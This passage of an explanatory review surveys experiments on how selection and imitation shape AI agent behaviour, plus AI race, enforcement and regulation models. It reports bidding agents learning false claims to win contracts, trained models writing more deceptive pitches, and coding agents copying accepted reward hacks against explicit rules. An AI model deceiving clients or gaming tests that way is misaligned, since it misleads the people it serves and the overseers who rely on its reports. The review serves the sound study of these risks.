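Where tokens cost money, the later prompts told agents to give no reasoning and answer as fast as possible, and one called its agent "a silent calculator". The prompts asked for step-by-step work and double-checking when errors cost money.

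Accuracy fell because accurate agents wrote more and so left fewer copies, not because agents were rewarded for being wrong. Claude gets long multiplications right more often when it writes out the steps, which uses more tokens. Accuracy and token use are therefore correlated traits, meaning they tend to change together because they share an underlying cause. Across all 1,751 agents, the two had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was nearly as strong without selection, so it came from the model and not from the market.

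No agent needed to know that it was under selection. The agents never learned the payment rule, their balances or whether their answers were right, and they had no memory of earlier rounds. Claude, which rewrote their prompts, didn't know which market the prompts were for. Some of its rewrites happened to ask for brevity, and the agents that received them stayed solvent long enough to supply the next prompts. In eight of the ten runs with a charge for tokens, all the final agents descended from a single founder, and inspecting any one of them for greed or deceit would have revealed only an instruction to be brief.

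The runs without selection help separate the effect of the market from the effect of rewriting. Accuracy rose in them too, perhaps because Claude tends to make prompts more elaborate. That rise could be chance, but if it was real, selection explains only part of the increase to 94%. The fall to 10% is more convincing evidence of selection, because accuracy rose in the runs without it.

Restraint could also spread because it is correlated with other useful traits. If the habit of thinking through who would suffer from a price war also prevents expensive mistakes, a market where such mistakes drive agents out could spread restraint even if nobody selects for it.

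Pilgrim and colleagues tested one model on one kind of problem. Their market had no customers who looked at the answers, whereas most buyers would soon replace a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten.

### Bidding with claims that nobody can check

Customers can also reward the wrong behaviour when they have to rely on what an agent tells them. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents compete for contracts in 50 scenarios. In one, a clothing brand wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder would charge as little as $3,500 but needs 21 days. The other needs only 10 days but can't charge less than $6,500, so neither can honestly promise to meet both conditions. The client, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders say. GPT-4o also audits the bids by comparing the bidders' claims with the facts, but the audit doesn't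 influence the client.

After a session of five rounds, one bidder reflected on why it had won or lost and rewrote its own instructions once. All six models tested, when given no guidance about honesty, won more contracts after the rewrite and made false claims in a larger share of their turns. GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns with false claims rose from 64% to 78%. Grok-4's win rate rose from 10% to 40%, and its share of turns with false claims rose from 36% to 48%.

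Every model had already said something false in at least 84% of its sessions before rewriting, so rewriting did not turn honest agents into liars. The size of the improvement is uncertain. The "before" figures are identical to those from a test in which each bidder made a single proposal and most contracts went to neither bidder. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to make an offer the client would accept at all.

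A smaller test compared three ways of guiding the rewriting, using ten scenarios and three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Max), all allowed to mislead the client. Agents on the neutral path got no advice. Agents on the honesty-guided path were told not to lie, because getting caught would ruin their reputation. Agents on the deception-guided path were told that ethics came second to winning.

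Gemini and Qwen made false claims in 82% of their turns on the neutral path. With deceptive guidance, Kimi made false claims in 70% of its turns and won 90% of its contracts. With honest guidance, which discouraged lying, Gemini and Kimi made false claims in only about 40% of their turns, yet Gemini won every contract.

But the honesty-guided agents still made false claims. Gemini and Kimi made more than five per session on the honesty-guided path, compared with fewer than four on the neutral one. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as a sign that honest bidding takes more rhetorical effort. Their measure counts falsehoods, though, so the higher number means only that the agents made more false claims in fewer turns. How a truthful bidder would have done remains unknown.

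Deception also transferred more easily to new contracts. When agents applied what they had learned in one scenario to nine others, Gemini and Qwen won every time after deceptive guidance. Qwen won 67% of the time after honest guidance, and agents that hadn't rewritten their instructions won between 11% and 22%. A bidder can falsely claim to meet the client's conditions in any scenario, but an honest bidder has to find a new selling point for each one.

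Bidders in this experiment faced no penalty for lying, despite the warning about reputation. The client never found out that the online shop would be a week late, and no bidder needed the client's business again. *Evolving Deception* shows what agents learn when claims win contracts and nobody checks delivery. It included only one round of rewriting, which is too few to show where the process would end.

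### Training on what an audience prefers

Selection can act on a model's answers instead of on whole agents. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote competing versions. Twenty people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose the version they preferred, and training made the model more likely to write like the winner. A second method also trained the model to predict what the audience would say about each version.

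The table shows the results of the second method. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points. The last column gives the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged as misrepresenting a product or spreading disinformation.

| Task and model | Gain from training | Deceptive messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% to 1.3% |
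| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% to 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% to 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% to 5.5% |

*Moloch's Bargain* is best known for the figures in its summary, such as a 6.3% gain in sales accompanied by a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. The two figures come from different training methods, and the corresponding election figures come from different models. The percentages also make rare events sound common, since the 14% rise meant about three more misleading pitches per thousand.

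Deception rose in five of the six cases in the table, despite instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. El and Zou also asked human participants to compare Llama's pitches from before and after training, to check whether the gains would carry over to people. The participants preferred the trained version in 56% of 925 comparisons.

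Success and deception did not always go together. Llama attracted more attention on social media while spreading less disinformation, and Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading for almost no gain. The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou repeated the training with simulated people described by age, income and education instead of by a life story, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% on average, but disinformation in elections didn't change. Deception seems to be another correlated trait, which spreads when the style an audience likes happens to come with falsehoods. Real shoppers can return a watch case that isn't silicone, and training with an audience that did so might make agents more honest.

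### Cheating that spreads by example

Restraint can also disappear without selection, if agents imitate what they see. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests contained a mistake, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made its program return the wrong answer that the faulty test expected.

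Most of the 17 experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions. When the record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record showed only honest work.

Agents apparently treated acceptance as a kind of permission. A sentence saying that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests was enough to make 30 of 68 solitary agents cheat, compared with 4 of 68 that saw an empty record without the sentence. The example of cheating also showed agents how to pass where every honest attempt had failed, which may be why rejection gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

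Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. The share of cheats grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds without warnings, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. In smaller teams, warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards.

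No agent in these experiments left more copies than another, so all of the change came from agents responding to what they saw. This can be much faster than selection, which takes many periods to change a population when one type of agent grows only slightly slower than another. In Vaid's teams, almost every agent that saw a cheat accepted had changed its behavior by the next round.

The effect of seeing an accepted cheat depended on the model and the situation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. The difference almost vanished when a new agent took over with only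 its predecessor's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. All the tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

Vaid's agents had a constraint against cheating, but most of those that saw an accepted cheat cheated too. An agent with a moral option could follow a bad example without breaking a rule. If it saw other shop agents getting rich by ruining their rivals, it would be permitted to do the same.

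### When partners can see who cooperates

Cooperation does better when agents can recognize a cheat and refuse to help it. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an early experiment of this kind, in which 12 agents each started with 10 units of a resource. In each round, a donor could give some of its units to another agent, which received twice as many. No pair met again, so the recipient couldn't give anything back to the donor. But the donor could see how much the recipient had given in the previous round, how much the recipient's partner in that round had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds.

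After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new ones read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the process continued for ten generations. According to a standard result about such games, a policy of helping only those with a good record can resist freeloaders when

q × b > c,

where q is the chance of knowing the recipient's record, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the donor. Since b was twice c in this game, agents needed to know the record more than half of the time. The rule resembles Hamilton's rule for helping relatives, with knowledge in place of kinship. It also suggests why deception did so well in the bidding experiment. The client knew nothing about a bidder's record, so q was zero, and no benefit from cooperation could have protected honest bidders.

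Knowing the record didn't make every model's agents more generous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more generous in three of their five runs. In those runs, the first generation had given away at least 50% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. GPT-4o agents became slightly less generous in all five runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents became more cooperative in some runs, but their cooperation then tended to fall sharply. When donors could see only one round back, cooperation among Claude agents grew less and the gains among Gemini agents disappeared.

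It isn't clear how much of this was due to selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Each model may have shifted the advice toward its own tendencies when rewriting it. Vallinder and Hughes did not run a control without selection, which is why Pilgrim and colleagues included one. The models tested are also old by now.

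Experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma have mostly favoured cooperation too. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) asked language models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies. The results generally tended towards cooperation, but when the models criticized and refined their work, the aggressive strategies improved most. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) repeated the test with newer models. Each simulated population started with four agents of each kind, and higher-scoring strategies tended to replace the others. Cooperation was the most common final outcome for ten of the twelve combinations of model and instructions. With GPT-5.4 Mini, cooperation prevailed in 53% of 500 runs, and in 70% when the model refined its strategies, so refinement doesn't always help aggression.

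Cooperation is also easier to sustain when a simple strategy can protect it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote programs to play for them. Cooperative programs did well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, perhaps because tit for tat is easy to write. The paper suggests that cooperation is harder to program in a game played by moving around a grid. *CoopEval* (2026) added mechanisms such as contracts to several games. When agents adapted towards the better performers, 90% to 100% of outcomes were cooperative.

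These results are better evidence about good strategy than about restraint. Vallinder and Hughes told every agent to finish with as many units as possible, so a generous agent was building a reputation that could earn it more units later. In *CoopEval*, the models most often justified cooperation by citing their own payoffs or how other players would respond, which are also reasons for a profit maximizer to cooperate.

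### Selfish agents in a simulated tribe

In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), Zhou, Tang and colleagues gave agents different moral dispositions instead of telling them all to win. They simulated a band of hunter-gatherers who could collect plants, hunt, share food, rob, fight and have children. Selfish agents cared only about themselves, and kin-focused agents also cared about their families. Reciprocal agents cared about those who showed similar concern for others, and universal agents cared about everyone. Each run started with two agents of each type, and children inherited their parents' type. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members after 80 steps.

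| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Little time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All settings | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Zhou and colleagues found that selfish agents survived least often overall, and they conclude that selection disfavoured these agents in every setting. But selfish agents tied with reciprocal agents when food was plentiful and outlasted kin-focused agents in two of the settings. With only four or eight runs per setting, small differences could easily be luck.

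Agents benefited from cooperating because hunting was dangerous and went better in groups. Universal agents did best when the labels showing each agent's type were hidden. Agents could still watch one another share or steal, and they soon identified the selfish ones by their aggression. This finding need not contradict the theoretical result that cheats win when nobody can see what anyone else wants. Reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative partners for selfish ones and refused to work with them. Universal agents avoided that mistake because they helped everyone.

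The selfish agents also had a handicap that a competent maximizer would not have. Newborns were so weak that they usually needed food from their parents, but Zhou and colleagues defined selfish agents as those that had children and did not feed them. An agent that maximized its number of descendants would have fed its children and hunted in groups whenever that helped. The experiment is therefore better evidence about narrow self-interest than about relentless maximizing.

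### Competition for mates

Changing what agents compete for can change how they behave even if their dispositions stay the same. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) placed 16 agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a small grid world where they could gather food, trade and attack one another. Every agent consumed 2 units of food per turn and died if it ran out. In one run, the agents made 76 attacks in 60 turns, and only three survived. In another version, half of the agents could propose to have offspring, and the other half could accept or refuse. That run had no attacks in 40 turns, and 12 agents were alive at the end.

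Pasichnyk suggests that the agents saw no sense in attacking potential mates. This is plausible, but agents choosing mates could see a suitor's strength and wealth, not its record of violence, so they couldn't easily reject aggressors. The mating version also had a smaller grid, fewer turns and a way to send messages. Pasichnyk ran it only once, and six runs of the survival game with the same food requirement had between 10 and 85 attacks, so a single peaceful run isn't strong evidence.

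The agents were peaceful because the model they all used behaved differently when agents had a reason to get along with their neighbours. Selection did not cause this, since offspring inherited physical attributes, not dispositions.

### What happens to a permission under selection

None of these studies tests moral options, which allow an agent to pass up a win. Pilgrim and colleagues' agents had no moral choice to make. Vaid's agents and the honesty-guided bidders had constraints, and the members of Zhou and colleagues' tribe were told to act according to their type. Some bidders did have a permission, but it allowed them to mislead a client in order to win.

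A direct test would need two groups of agents with the same model and information. One group would have instructions to maximize profit. The other would also have permission to give up profit to spare a rival. Researchers would copy the more successful agents in each group and run a control without selection. They would record how often agents used the permission and how many still had it.

Agents could use a permission to hold back less over time, even if the share of agents that have it stays the same. Suppose every shop agent has this permission and starts with equal wealth. A third never use it, a third use it half of the time, and a third use it at every opportunity, and their wealth grows by 10%, 9% and 8% per period respectively. After 100 periods, the agents that never use it own 64% of all wealth, and those that always use it own 10%. Weighted by wealth, use of the permission has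 fallen from 50% of opportunities to 23%. Every agent still has the permission, so reading their instructions would not reveal the change.

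## Whether the safety gain survives without coordination or enforcement

Shop agents that spare their rivals can become rare in three ways. They may lose market share to profit-maximizing agents, their owners may retrain or replace them, or they may keep the moral option to spare rivals but stop using it.

These changes happen at different speeds and need different remedies. Restrained agents that grow slightly slower take many periods to lose much of their share of wealth, but an owner can replace an agent in an afternoon. A subsidy might stop restrained agents from losing share, and a rule for developers might stop some retraining. Neither would help much if agents stopped using their option not to maximize.

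People can also lose the safety gain while restrained agents are still common. Suppose each profit-maximizing agent has a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster. Ten of them create a yearly risk of almost 10%, whether they share the market with ten restrained agents or ten thousand. Restrained agents reduce that risk only if they replace maximizers or can stop them. If each maximizer instead does a little harm in proportion to how much business it does, restrained agents with half the market prevent about half the harm.

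### When developers race

A developer may build less restraint into its agents than it would like, because it expects its competitors to do the same. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of choice. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

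If nobody knows any team's skill, including their own, each of n teams settles on

s = μ ÷ (e × n),

or on complete safety if this comes to 1 or more.

Suppose there are two teams, μ is 1, and each team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, so e is 1. If both are completely safe, each has a 50% chance of success. But if one team lowers its safety to 0.82, it wins the race two thirds of the time and succeeds 54% of the time. The other team has the same incentive, so although both would prefer complete safety, neither can bring it about alone. They end up with a safety level of 0.5, where each succeeds only 25% of the time and the chance of disaster is 50%.

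Five such teams would face an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity fell by half, two teams would take every precaution, and five would face a 60% chance of disaster. No rule is needed when μ (the importance of skill relative to risk-taking) is at least e × n (enmity times the number of teams), because a team then gains too little from cutting corners to make it worthwhile. This happens when skill matters much more than the speed gained by taking risks, or when the teams don't much mind who wins.

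Better information can make the race more dangerous. With two bitter rivals and a μ of 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows either team's skill, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows it is far ahead can be careful and still win, but one with a rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions. Inspectors who work inside AI companies might therefore do better to publish whether a company is following the rules than how capable its unreleased models are.

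In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) worked out when careless development harms the developers themselves. In their model, two developers must complete a series of steps to win a large prize. A careless developer works s times as fast as a careful one, but with probability p it suffers a setback that wipes out its earnings.

Suppose a careful developer needs 100 units of time to win a prize of 10,000, and a careless one works 1.5 times as fast. If we leave out the small costs and earnings along the way, the developers' average earnings per unit of time are as follows.

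| Chance of a setback | Both careful | Both careless | Careless against careful | Careful against careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | 0 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| 70% | 50 | 22.5 | 45 | 0 |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | 0 |

With a 20% chance of a setback, both developers do better by racing, so a safety rule would only cost them money. With a 60% chance, each earns more by being careless whatever the other does, but both would earn more if both were careful, so a rule would help them. With a 90% chance, careless developers earn so little that care spreads without a rule when developers copy whoever does best.

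In the intermediate case, 70%, the problem is trust. A developer gains nothing by being careless if its rival is careful, but when the rival is careless, the careful developer earns nothing. A believable agreement might be enough, even without a penalty for breaking it.

Careless developers work s times as fast as careful ones. If p is above 1 − 1/s, the two developers are better off both being careful, and if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), care tends to spread. When s is 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%, and the developers need coordination or enforcement only if p is between them.

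These thresholds count only what happens to the developers. With a 20% chance of a setback, carelessness earns the pair an extra 20, but a rule against it would still be worthwhile if carelessness harmed bystanders by more than that. The model may also make caution look worse than it is, because a careful developer never wins the prize from a careless one, even if the careless one suffers a setback.

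In many of the simulations by Han and colleagues, careful developers and those that copy their rival's last move did better when the race was so long that ordinary earnings mattered more than the prize. An agent that runs a shop is closer to this case, since it earns a little every month and can't quickly win the whole market. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, makes a similar point about AI development, where most models assume that the winner takes everything. It mentions the Windfall Clause, a proposal to share extraordinary AI profits widely. Sharing the prize would lower what *Racing to the Precipice* calls enmity, because losing would be less bad.

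Losing share can lead developers to remove restraint. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a race like the one that Han and colleagues modelled. Those who fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. So if restrained agents earn slightly less, their developers may remove the restraint before competition gradually eliminates those agents. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), frontier language models played the same kind of game and followed more extreme policies than people did, which is a reason not to let an AI decide whether to remove restraint.

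Faster safety research would not necessarily end the race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can develop AI at any speed up to a maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Even if that rate is almost as high as the firms' maximum speed, it is still an equilibrium for both to race, because neither gains by slowing down alone.

### When a fine is enough

A rule can stop this if breaking it costs more than it gains. Suppose an owner gains 10 when an agent breaks a rule, and the fine is 50. An owner who maximizes expected profit will obey if

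chance of detection × 50 ≥ 10,

so inspectors must detect at least 20% of violations. If they also confiscate the gain, about 17% is enough.

To deter violations, a fine has to be large compared with what the violator could win. In the model by Han and colleagues, a careless developer that gets caught loses only its earnings from one step. When a step earns 4 and the prize is 10,000, that penalty makes almost no difference, even if inspectors catch half of all violations.

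A fine of 50 also deters violations only to the extent that inspectors can collect it. If an agent's company has paid out its profits and holds only 12, inspectors must detect 83% of violations to deter them. If the company holds 8, even detecting every violation is not enough.

Because agents are cheap to copy, an owner could easily run each copy through a separate small company and start another whenever inspectors shut one down. If a new copy costs a tenth of what the owner gains from each violation, losing the old one does little to deter the owner.

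But copies also make agents easier to catch, because they probably all behave alike. Suppose an owner gains 10 from each of 100 copies that break the rule, and inspectors have an independent 1% chance of catching each copy. If inspectors fine the owner 50 for each copy they catch, the owner expects to pay 50 in total for a gain of 1,000. If catching one copy lets them fine the owner 50 for every copy, they have a 63% chance of doing so, and the owner expects to pay about 3,170 for the same gain.

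An operator in another country may ignore the fine. If inspectors detect 40% of its violations but can collect only a quarter of the fines, the operator expects to pay 5 and still comes out ahead. A government could require a deposit of 50 for every agent that does business with its citizens. This would also address the problems of cheap copies and companies with no assets, but it wouldn't affect an agent that steals from those citizens or earns its money elsewhere.

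No deposit could cover a disaster that costs more than the developer owns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls legal liability a vital tool but argues that it isn't enough alone, because the incentives are misaligned. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has the same financial reason to avoid a disaster that ruins only the company as one that also ruins everybody else.

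Restrained agents can make enforcement easier. Suppose there are 1,000 agents, inspectors can examine 100 a year, and an examination always detects a violation if there is one. A violator has a 10% chance of being caught, half of what the example requires. If inspectors could confirm that 600 agents have a reliable constraint, they could examine only the other 400 and catch 25% of violators.

A government might also let developers choose whether to promise to act safely, and punish only those who break that promise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) found that this led to good outcomes in every version of a short race that it modelled. This approach avoids punishing developers for taking risks when racing is better for everyone. It depends on developers having a reason to promise, such as others being careful only with those who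 do.

### Enforcing a constraint or an option

Inspectors need to find only one forbidden act, such as a bribe, to show that an agent broke a constraint. A moral option forbids nothing, so no single act shows that an agent has stopped using it. Suppose a shop agent normally spares a weak rival one time in five. It would still attack ten in a row about 11% of the time. To notice a real change, inspectors would need a long record of the occasions when it could have held back, including those when nothing happened. If they fined the agent for holding back too rarely, they would turn its permission into a duty.

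Governments could instead regulate how developers build agents. They might ban agents built to maximize profit, or any other quantity, without limit. Since any behaviour is consistent with maximizing something, the ban would have to refer to things inspectors can check, such as training rewards and standing instructions. It could forbid developers from training an agent on profit alone or penalizing it for sparing a rival. Governments could also require agents to ask a person before spending more than a set amount or taking over more than a set share of a market.

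Such a ban would make it harder for owners to train restraint out of their agents, but it wouldn't make the agents use their options not to maximize. A developer might also set the limits too high to affect what the agents do. A limit low enough to affect their behavior is a constraint, and inspectors could enforce it like any other.

Inspectors would need to see the training as well as the finished agent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that leading AI companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees to check how the companies train their models. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which committed to this step. A few large companies are easier to monitor than millions of agents, but anyone with enough computing power can retrain an open-weight model without an evaluator present.

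### Training that undoes good conduct

An owner can remove an agent's restraint without meaning to, by giving it further training that rewards only results. Brennan and colleagues analysed how long good conduct would survive this. Suppose a shop agent has met weak rivals 100 times, and people have always rewarded it for sparing them. The agent began with no preference and acts on a running count of which choice earned the reward. Its owner then trains it in a setting that rewards only profit. After n more meetings with weak rivals, the chance that it attacks the next one is

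(1 + n) ÷ (102 + n).

The agent needs 100 meetings of the new kind before it is as likely to attack as not, but it will probably have attacked at least once by the 12th. If it had started with 1,000 lessons in sparing rivals, these figures would be 1,000 and 37. Ten times as much good training makes the agent's tendency to spare rivals last ten times as long, but it takes only about three times as many meetings to reach the first attack. If 100 copies meet rivals at the same time, at least one will probably attack by their fourth meeting, even after 1,000 lessons.

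Agents that forget earlier training are easier to corrupt. Suppose each meeting moves an agent's tendency a tenth of the way towards whichever choice earned the reward. Seven meetings that reward only profit would then reverse that tendency, however much good training came before. Such an agent stays restrained only if people keep rewarding restraint.

A built-in prohibition doesn't wear off, because the agent can't take the forbidden action. It is most useful when one violation would end the whole deployment, for example by leading a regulator to withdraw the model. Suppose people never reward a certain act, and the opportunity arises 139 times. An agent that starts with no preference and learns as it goes will commit the act 4.5 times on average. Even if developers start it with the caution that 10,000 lessons would produce, a deployment of 100 copies has only a 25% chance of avoiding any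 violation, compared with 100% under a prohibition.

But a mistaken prohibition can eliminate the agents that follow it. If people actually reward the prohibited act 5% of the time, and agents that refuse it on those occasions leave no copies, a lineage with the prohibition lasts for 20 opportunities on average. A deployment of 100 copies with the prohibition has a 0.1% chance of lasting for 139 opportunities, compared with 92% if the copies start with no preference and learn.

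Most real mistakes would do less damage than this, since customers often keep an agent that has refused a request. Brennan and colleagues show that if some copies of an agent survive its refusals, always refusing can be the best policy even when people occasionally reward the act. Prohibitions therefore work well for acts that people are confident they will never want, such as seizing a power station, but poorly for everyday pricing, where people's judgments vary and change.

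Later training may make a language model less likely to follow an instruction never to make large purchases, but a payment system that blocks them works whatever the model has learned. Developers can't protect a moral option, the permission not to maximize, in the same way. They can write the permission into an agent's instructions permanently, but the agent may still learn from rewards for profit never to use it.

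Agents may also behave well until the stakes rise. Brennan and colleagues trained neural networks to repeat actions that had earned rewards. In situations where people never rewarded the task, the networks always followed the rule if the task was worth no more than in training. When it was worth twice as much as anything they had met, they broke the rule 69% to 83% of the time. The networks were tiny and the setting was artificial, but the result suggests that inspectors should test agents at stakes well above those of ordinary business.

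### Agents that insist on fairness

AI agents can do some of the enforcement themselves by treating fair and unfair partners differently. Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* using the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a receiver part of a sum of money and both get nothing if the receiver refuses. Proposers here offered either half or a tenth. Some receivers accepted any offer, and others insisted on half. The 100 people in each role tended to copy whoever earned the most, while the AI agents had fixed strategies.

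Generous AI proposers, which always offered half, were the least effective. Receivers got half from them whether or not they insisted on it, so people had no reason to start insisting, and human proposers could make low offers without being refused. When people copied success very reliably, adding generous AI proposers had no effect. Under the same conditions, it took about 58 AI receivers that refused every low offer to make both groups fair.

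Song and colleagues then tried AI proposers that offer half to receivers who insist on it and a tenth to everyone else, so a receiver earns five times as much by insisting on half. This approach sustained fairness in both groups and required far fewer AI agents.

This strategy is open to an agent with a moral option, but not to one that must make everyone a fair offer. Its drawback is that people who have to accept bad offers keep getting them. The model also assumes that AI proposers know in advance what each receiver will accept.

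The model also doesn't show that such agents would last in a market, because its AI agents can't lose customers, go bankrupt or be retrained. A strict receiver gives up a tenth of the sum each time it refuses a low offer, and a competitor that accepts everything would earn more until proposers changed their offers.

### Anthropic's delay

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. No rule required the delay. The company wanted more time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay very substantial, because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks would be half of its lead.

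This is a real example of a competitor slowing down alone, although the competitor was a developer rather than an AI agent. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continued during the delay. The estimate doesn't measure how much safer the extra work might make the AI model.

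Another of Anthropic's commitments may matter more. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. According to Lifland, continuing this practice throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

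A developer that acts alone could do more good if other companies followed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that they often do. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". If he is right, a developer can recover some of what it loses through restraint. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic also makes its rivals race faster by trying to stay ahead, and that its safety standards are still far too low.

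*两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese news report from Yicai, describes a statement that OpenAI published on the day Anthropic announced its delay. OpenAI said it had already paused training and evaluation of its strongest models in September, and that the pause had done real harm to its competitive position. Two companies have therefore shown that they can withstand a short pause. By early December, it was too soon to tell whether their rivals would also pause or use the time to catch up.

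A company that gives up part of its lead for safety also has less to give up later. In *Racing to the Precipice*, when every team knows its own and its rivals' skill, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between teams. A leader that gives up half of its lead this year can be only half as cautious next year without falling behind, when its models may be more dangerous.

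Many people in the industry doubt that companies can solve this separately. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies warn that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. Amodei also thinks a company can take only the first of his three steps, admitting outside evaluators, by itself. The other two are common limits among companies in democratic countries and coordination with authoritarian governments.

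Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much coordination is needed. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. This would probably require an international agreement, because the US lead over China is much shorter than that. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate one. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

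### A single authority

One authority with power over every competitor could solve most of these problems. Developers would have nobody to race against, and no operator could escape a fine by moving abroad. As Bostrom argued, such an authority may also be the only way to stop evolution from eliminating what people value. *Racing to the Precipice* also suggests that having fewer competitors helps, since merging five bitter rivals into two lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 50% in the example above.

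But nobody could enforce a rule against the authority itself. A fine deters only if someone can detect the violation and collect the money, and nobody can collect from a power that controls everyone else. The authority's restraint would depend entirely on its own values and those of whoever later controlled it. If it chose a bad policy, no other country would be free to try a better one. An AI that maximized impartial good would be especially dangerous in this position, because it would have the power to carry out whatever it judged best.

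Whether the authority is worth the risk depends on what else people could do. Suppose unrestricted competition has a 30% chance of destroying most of what people value, and an authority would prevent this but has a 20% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny that is just as bad. The authority is then the better choice, unless treaties and inspections could reduce the risk from competition to, say, 15%. Nobody knows the real figures, but the example shows why it matters to find out how well weaker forms of enforcement work.

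People already disagree about who should have even limited power over the pace of AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous. But he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company may sincerely want everyone to slow down and also benefit from a rule that keeps its rivals behind.

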